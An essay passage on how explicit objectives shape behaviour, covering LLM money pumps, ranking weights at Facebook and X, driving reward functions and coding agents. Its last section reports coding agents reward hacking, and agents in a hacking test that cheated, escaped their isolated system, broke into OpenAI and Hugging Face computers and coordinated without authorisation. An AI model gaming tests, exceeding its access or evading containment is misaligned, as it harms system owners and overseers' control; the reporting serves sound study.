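Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe that the training objectives matched what the designers wanted. They split bias into two parts, the gap between the model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. If a more capable model had less variance and followed its training objective more closely, only the second gap would remain. They therefore worry that consistent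 errors will come to dominate where designers reward the wrong thing. This concern applies to the boat race and the blocked slip road, where agents became good at something their designers didn't want, so the forecast of accidents depends on designers choosing the right reward.

### Goldstein's money pump

A low rate of circular preferences may not protect a language model from money pumps. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models remain exploitable however large they become, because picking the most likely answer is a different task from picking the most valuable action.

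Imagine a model that has to choose between A, B and C two at a time, in separate conversations. Its probabilities for the possible answers reflect uncertainty about which ranking is right:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When asked to choose between A and B, the model answers "A" with a probability of 0.6, because A is above B in the first and third rankings. It also chooses B over C with a probability of 0.6, because of the first two rankings, and C over A with a probability of 0.6, because of the last three. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a trader could run a money pump on it by offering those three swaps.

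The arithmetic is the same as for the company board whose majority votes formed a cycle. An expected utility maximiser with the same doubts would avoid the problem by averaging each option's score over the rankings.

The same mechanism can expose the model to a Dutch book. In another of Goldstein's examples, two events can't both happen, and the model's most likely answers give a 30% chance for the first, 40% for the second, and only 30% for either one happening. A bookmaker who trades tickets that pay $100 with the model at those odds can take $40 from it whatever happens.

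Models that sample their answers at random are more likely to accept all three swaps. With the probabilities in the table, a model that draws each answer independently would do so about 22% of the time, and any uncertainty between two rankings creates some risk of this.

The argument has three main assumptions. First, the model's probabilities must reflect the meaning of the questions, so that its answers about A and B fit its answers about B and C. Second, the model must be uncertain enough, and in the right pattern, because a model that puts 90% on one ranking and always gives its most likely answer will follow that ranking. Third, the trader must ask each question in a new conversation, because within a single conversation the model can read its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. Goldstein therefore suggests that each conversation might contain a coherent agent, even if the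 underlying model isn't one.

These conditions make the title too strong as a prediction about any particular model. Goldstein proves that circles can arise in a next-word predictor but leaves open how common they are. The experiments by Mazeika's team and by Wang and colleagues, whom Goldstein helped to supervise, suggest that circles become rarer in more capable models. But the ladder experiment met several of Goldstein's conditions, with separate questions and a temperature of 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer. It found many reversals between close options. A trader looking for a money pump would search among such options, much as the Go adversary searched for the rare positions that KataGo misjudged.

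Keeping a record of its trades or using ordinary software to compare prices could also protect the model from the money pump. Goldstein suggests that people might use this weakness to take resources away from a dangerous AI by trading with it. That would work only until somebody gave the AI a record of its trades.

### Which kinds of coherence researchers have found

Capable language models without an explicit utility function can still rank very different outcomes consistently. Their rankings are less consistent when the options are close or the format changes, and they predict less reliably how much effort the models will make.

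| Kind of coherence | Result |
|---|---|
| Preferences between varied outcomes don't run in circles | Found in over 99% of sampled triples in the largest models |
| Lotteries are worth the average utility of their outcomes | Closer in more capable models, but not exact |
| Improving an option never makes it less attractive | Fails in 20% to 75% of tests, depending on the instruction-trained model |
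| Strength of preference doesn't depend on the menu | Often fails, though the order usually survives |
| One utility function fits different kinds of question | Fails for the prices that Ford and colleagues collected for use by other agents |
| Preferences affect advice, refusals and estimates | Found in several frontier models |
| Preferences affect effort | Mostly not found |
| Repeated attempts produce the same mistakes | Less often as reasoning gets longer |

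Completeness is still largely untested, because nearly all of these experiments force the model to choose. The ladders offer a way to test it. If a model splits its answers evenly between a statement and step 4 of a ladder, and still does so when step 5 replaces step 4, it may have a preferential gap like the one Thornley wants to build into agents, or it may just have a habit of answering "A". Researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether its answers follow the position of the options, and by letting it decline to choose.

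## Ranking systems, driving software and coding agents with written objectives

Companies and public operators already run systems with written objectives at a far larger scale than any experiment. Individual cases from these systems can show that a kind of failure happens, and internal documents sometimes trace it to a single number in a formula. But these cases can't show how common the failure is, because journalists seldom write about formulas that work, and they rarely show what the same system would have done without the formula.

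### Scheduling power plants

Many electricity grid operators choose which power plants to run using software that minimises a written cost function. The function adds up the costs of starting the plants and producing the power, and the software searches for the cheapest schedule that meets expected demand. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising a utility equal to minus that cost, so the software uses an explicit utility function for every schedule.

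Suppose a city needs 700 megawatts for an hour. Plant A can supply up to 500 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B up to 400 at $50. The cheapest schedule takes 500 from A and 200 from B, and costs $20,000. If the power line from A can carry only 400 megawatts, B has to supply 300 and the cost rises to $23,000. Anyone with the same numbers can repeat the calculation and work out that each extra megawatt of capacity on the line would save $30 an hour.

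This works well because meters measure the power and everyone accepts dollars as the unit of cost. The limit on the line is a hard constraint, so no saving elsewhere can justify a schedule that overloads it. A limit on the probability of breakage made the delivery robot abandon its own plan, but a fixed limit on a power line only rules out some schedules, and the software can still rank the rest by cost. If a plant's owner complains about a schedule, an auditor can rerun the program with the original data.

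Even so, the schedule isn't perfectly predictable. A real grid may have hundreds of plants, each either on or off, and the software usually stops once it has proved that its schedule costs only slightly more than the cheapest possible one. Two runs with different settings can therefore produce schedules that cost almost the same but switch on different plants, which matters a great deal to the plants' owners. Operators also keep spare capacity for breakdowns, and they usually set the amount by a fixed rule instead of averaging over everything that could go wrong.

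The formula can also give poor results when its inputs are incomplete or wrong. It accounts for pollution only if somebody sets a price or a limit for it. In many markets the owners submit their own prices, so an owner with few competitors may profit by overstating its costs. Regulators have to watch for this.

### Facebook's points for anger

Social networks rank posts with formulas that are much harder to check. Facebook's learned models estimate how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways. In simplified form, the program multiplies each probability by a weight that people have chosen, then adds up the results:

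score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + …

In January 2018 Facebook announced a new goal for its News Feed, "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe how Facebook scored these interactions. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or a message 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

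A like earns 1 point and a comment earns 30, whether the comment is friendly or angry. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a friend's dog and a 0.5% chance of commenting on it. The photo's expected score is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. A post insulting a politician, with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment, scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65, so it ranks above the photo.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change was meant to strengthen people's relationships and improve their well-being. The documents show that the company was also worried about a decline in comments and original posts. The formula slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, although people spent less time on the site, as Facebook had predicted. Staff also found that users got more meaning from posts by people close to them. But in repeated surveys that summer,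 many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

Company researchers found that publishers and political parties had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Testing the weights on old posts alone would not have revealed this effect, because people wrote the new posts in response to the weights.

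Some of the trouble was foreseeable from the formula, though. According to Nieman Lab (2021), one employee asked whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report how the weights changed:

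| Date | Angry reaction | "Love" and "sad" reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes | 4 likes |
| 2020 | 1.5 likes | 1.5 likes |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 likes |

After the last change, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active. This is unusually good evidence about a single weight, because the company changed it and measured the results. The evidence is imperfect because Facebook adjusted other weights in the same period. For example, a single-character comment had counted as much as 15 likes, and now counted for nothing.

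Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the *Washington Post* article by Merrill and Oremus gives a misleading impression, because Facebook had raised the weight of all five new emoji, not just "angry". The article's figures support this objection. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, the angry reactions would have earned only about 3% as many points as the likes. But their influence was concentrated on the posts that provoked them, which were often the harmful ones.

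The documents also describe a safeguard that failed for posts with very high scores. When Facebook's software classified a post as bad, it could halve the post's score. The average score was a few hundred, so halving it usually pushed a post far down the feed. But the formula had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. A grid operator avoids this problem by excluding an unsafe schedule instead of adding to its cost.

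Facebook chose its original weights in a hurry. Someone at the company asked, in an internal note quoted by CNN Business, how it could set them with "rigorous research and science" in little over a month. Facebook replied that it had done a significant amount of research and had tested several versions. Managers also came to treat the resulting score as a target. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg was willing to test a change that might reduce the spread of false and divisive posts, but not to launch it if it materially lowered the score for meaningful interactions.

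Hagey and Horwitz's documents revealed a lot about Facebook's reasoning, but nobody can calculate from them how much angry content the site would have had under another ranking formula. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

### What the published Twitter and X weights reveal

Twitter published its ranking formula in March 2023, which no other major social network had done. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains what outsiders could learn from it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The formula weighted negative feedback heavily, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. But Twitter kept the learned models private to protect users' data, and without them nobody outside the company could work out why a particular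 post had appeared in somebody's feed. Twitter also changed the weights so often that it stored them separately from the code, and it had already updated the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote.

A newsletter article by helloai, *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, gives two of the weights. A report to the moderators counted for about −369, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted for +75. A one in 1,000 chance of a report therefore lowered a post's score by 0.37 points, about as much as a one in 200 chance of such a reply raised it.

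Twitter, now called X, has since replaced that program. It published the new program's structure in January 2026, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that how the program evaluated posts was still unclear. X added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like").

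X gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234, and a false claim soon spread that one report cancels out 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability of an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X also gives rare actions larger weights so that they have some effect on the score. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like contributes 0.05 points and the copied link only 0.02, even though copying a link has a weight 40 times larger. Publishing a formula helps people predict a system only if they also know what its terms mean and roughly how large they are.

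### Comparing a feed with and without the formula

Twitter also let users choose a feed that showed the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Its order doesn't depend on predictions of what anyone will enjoy, and anyone can foresee it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used this feed as a baseline in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which makes their study much closer to a controlled comparison than the Facebook documents are.

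In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the top ten posts from both versions of each user's feed. They mixed the posts and asked the user about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. They preregistered their main hypotheses and analysis.

The differences are in standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the average post from the formula's feed ranks above about 68% of posts in the chronological feed.

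| What users reported | Formula compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Their own feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The formula was therefore slightly better than no formula at finding posts that people said they wanted, but worse for political posts. Twitter's own experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the site, so it succeeded by the standard of engagement. Its designers would have needed to ask users which posts they wanted to notice the problem.

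Milli and colleagues then ranked the same 20 or so posts by users' stated preferences. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards that side as before. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and designers who switched to them would have to decide whether to accept a feed with fewer posts from users' political opponents.

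The study covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also doesn't show that ranking changes people's politics in the long run. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment that changed Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how users felt about the other party.

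### How much crash risk a driving formula accepts

A formula can also contain a trade-off that its designers did not intend. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for such trade-offs in 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving software. They examined ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward function and the related settings.

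Knox and colleagues' simplest test compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometre and takes away 20 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, the car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 20 = 30 and the parked car scores 0, so the function ranks the crash higher. The researchers could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those ranked the crash higher.

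The other test finds the chance of arriving safely at which the reward function scores setting off the same, on average, as staying parked. The trip ends in either a safe arrival or a crash halfway. Suppose the designers raise the crash penalty to 100 points, so that crashing halfway scores −50, arriving scores 100 and staying parked still scores 0. The break-even chance of arriving safely is then one-third, or two crashes for every safe arrival. The car covers 10 kilometres on a safe trip and 5 on each trip that ends in a crash, so at break-even it crashes once every 10 kilometres on average. To raise that distance to a million kilometres, the designers would need a penalty of 10 million points.

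Knox and colleagues compared the break-even points with American accident statistics. Even the most cautious of the nine functions had a break-even crash rate 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

Knox and colleagues accept that a huge penalty can teach an inexperienced program never to leave its parking space. They suggest starting with a program that already drives better, or raising the penalty gradually during training. The final reward function should still reflect the risk people would accept on a real road.

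Of the 19 publications, 13 rewarded habits instead of results, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually help, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the trained program drove acceptably.

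Designers had tuned away the bad behaviour they could see, which may explain why Knox and colleagues saw no spectacular failures like the boat that circled in CoastRunners. But the tuning fits one learning program in the conditions where they tested it, and a more capable program or a different road could expose the trade-off still in the formula. These counts concern research software and measure which outcomes the formulas score higher, not how often any car crashed.

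*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers still pay too little attention to designing reward functions, and adds that the same limitations apply outside reinforcement learning, to the objectives in driving software built from separate modules. Yet Knox and colleagues found a preference for crashing using only arithmetic, and any of the teams could have done the same before training began.

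### Coding agents that look for the answers

Developers train coding agents partly by rewarding them when the programs they write pass tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for working software. If the only test of an adding program checks that 2 + 3 gives 5, an agent can earn the full reward with a program that always returns 5.

How often agents hack their score depends heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model did so in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR tentatively attributed the difference to o3 being able to read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Writing an objective as an explicit formula lets people inspect it, but an agent that can also read the formula may use it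 to find shortcuts.

Training can reduce how often models take shortcuts. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that its new models did so 65% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tasks where shortcuts are especially likely. Because Anthropic chose such tasks deliberately, the figure measures improvement between models, not how often users would encounter shortcuts.

In July 2026 this kind of behaviour caused a serious security incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were taking a test of their hacking skills inside a supposedly isolated system. Many looked for the solutions instead of solving the tasks. In the process they escaped the system and broke into computers belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the attempt to cheat was a primary cause of the incident. It also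 blames the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication and their habit of adopting one another's goals.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they kept working because they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

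An engineer who had read the real scoring program would therefore have predicted that the agents would stop once they had the answer. To predict what they did, the engineer would have needed to know what they believed about the scoring. Even that wouldn't have been enough, because agents with the same kind of task behaved differently. Some saw what the others were doing, judged it wrong and refused to take part.

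The incident is weak evidence of how often coding agents cheat in ordinary use, because the agents were working on extremely hard tasks with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. However, OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had then reinforced it.

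OpenAI now plans to score how an agent completes a task as well as whether it does, and to reward agents that correctly report a broken task or stop safely. Suppose a solution earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. An agent facing an impossible task gains nothing by stopping, so it does better to cheat even if cheating has only a 5% chance of success. Awarding 0.3 points for stopping would remove that incentive. But if stopping always earned 0.3 points, an agent with a 20% chance of solving a difficult task honestly would also do better to give up. The designers can avoid this by awarding the points only when the task is impossible, but they would have to know which tasks are impossible.
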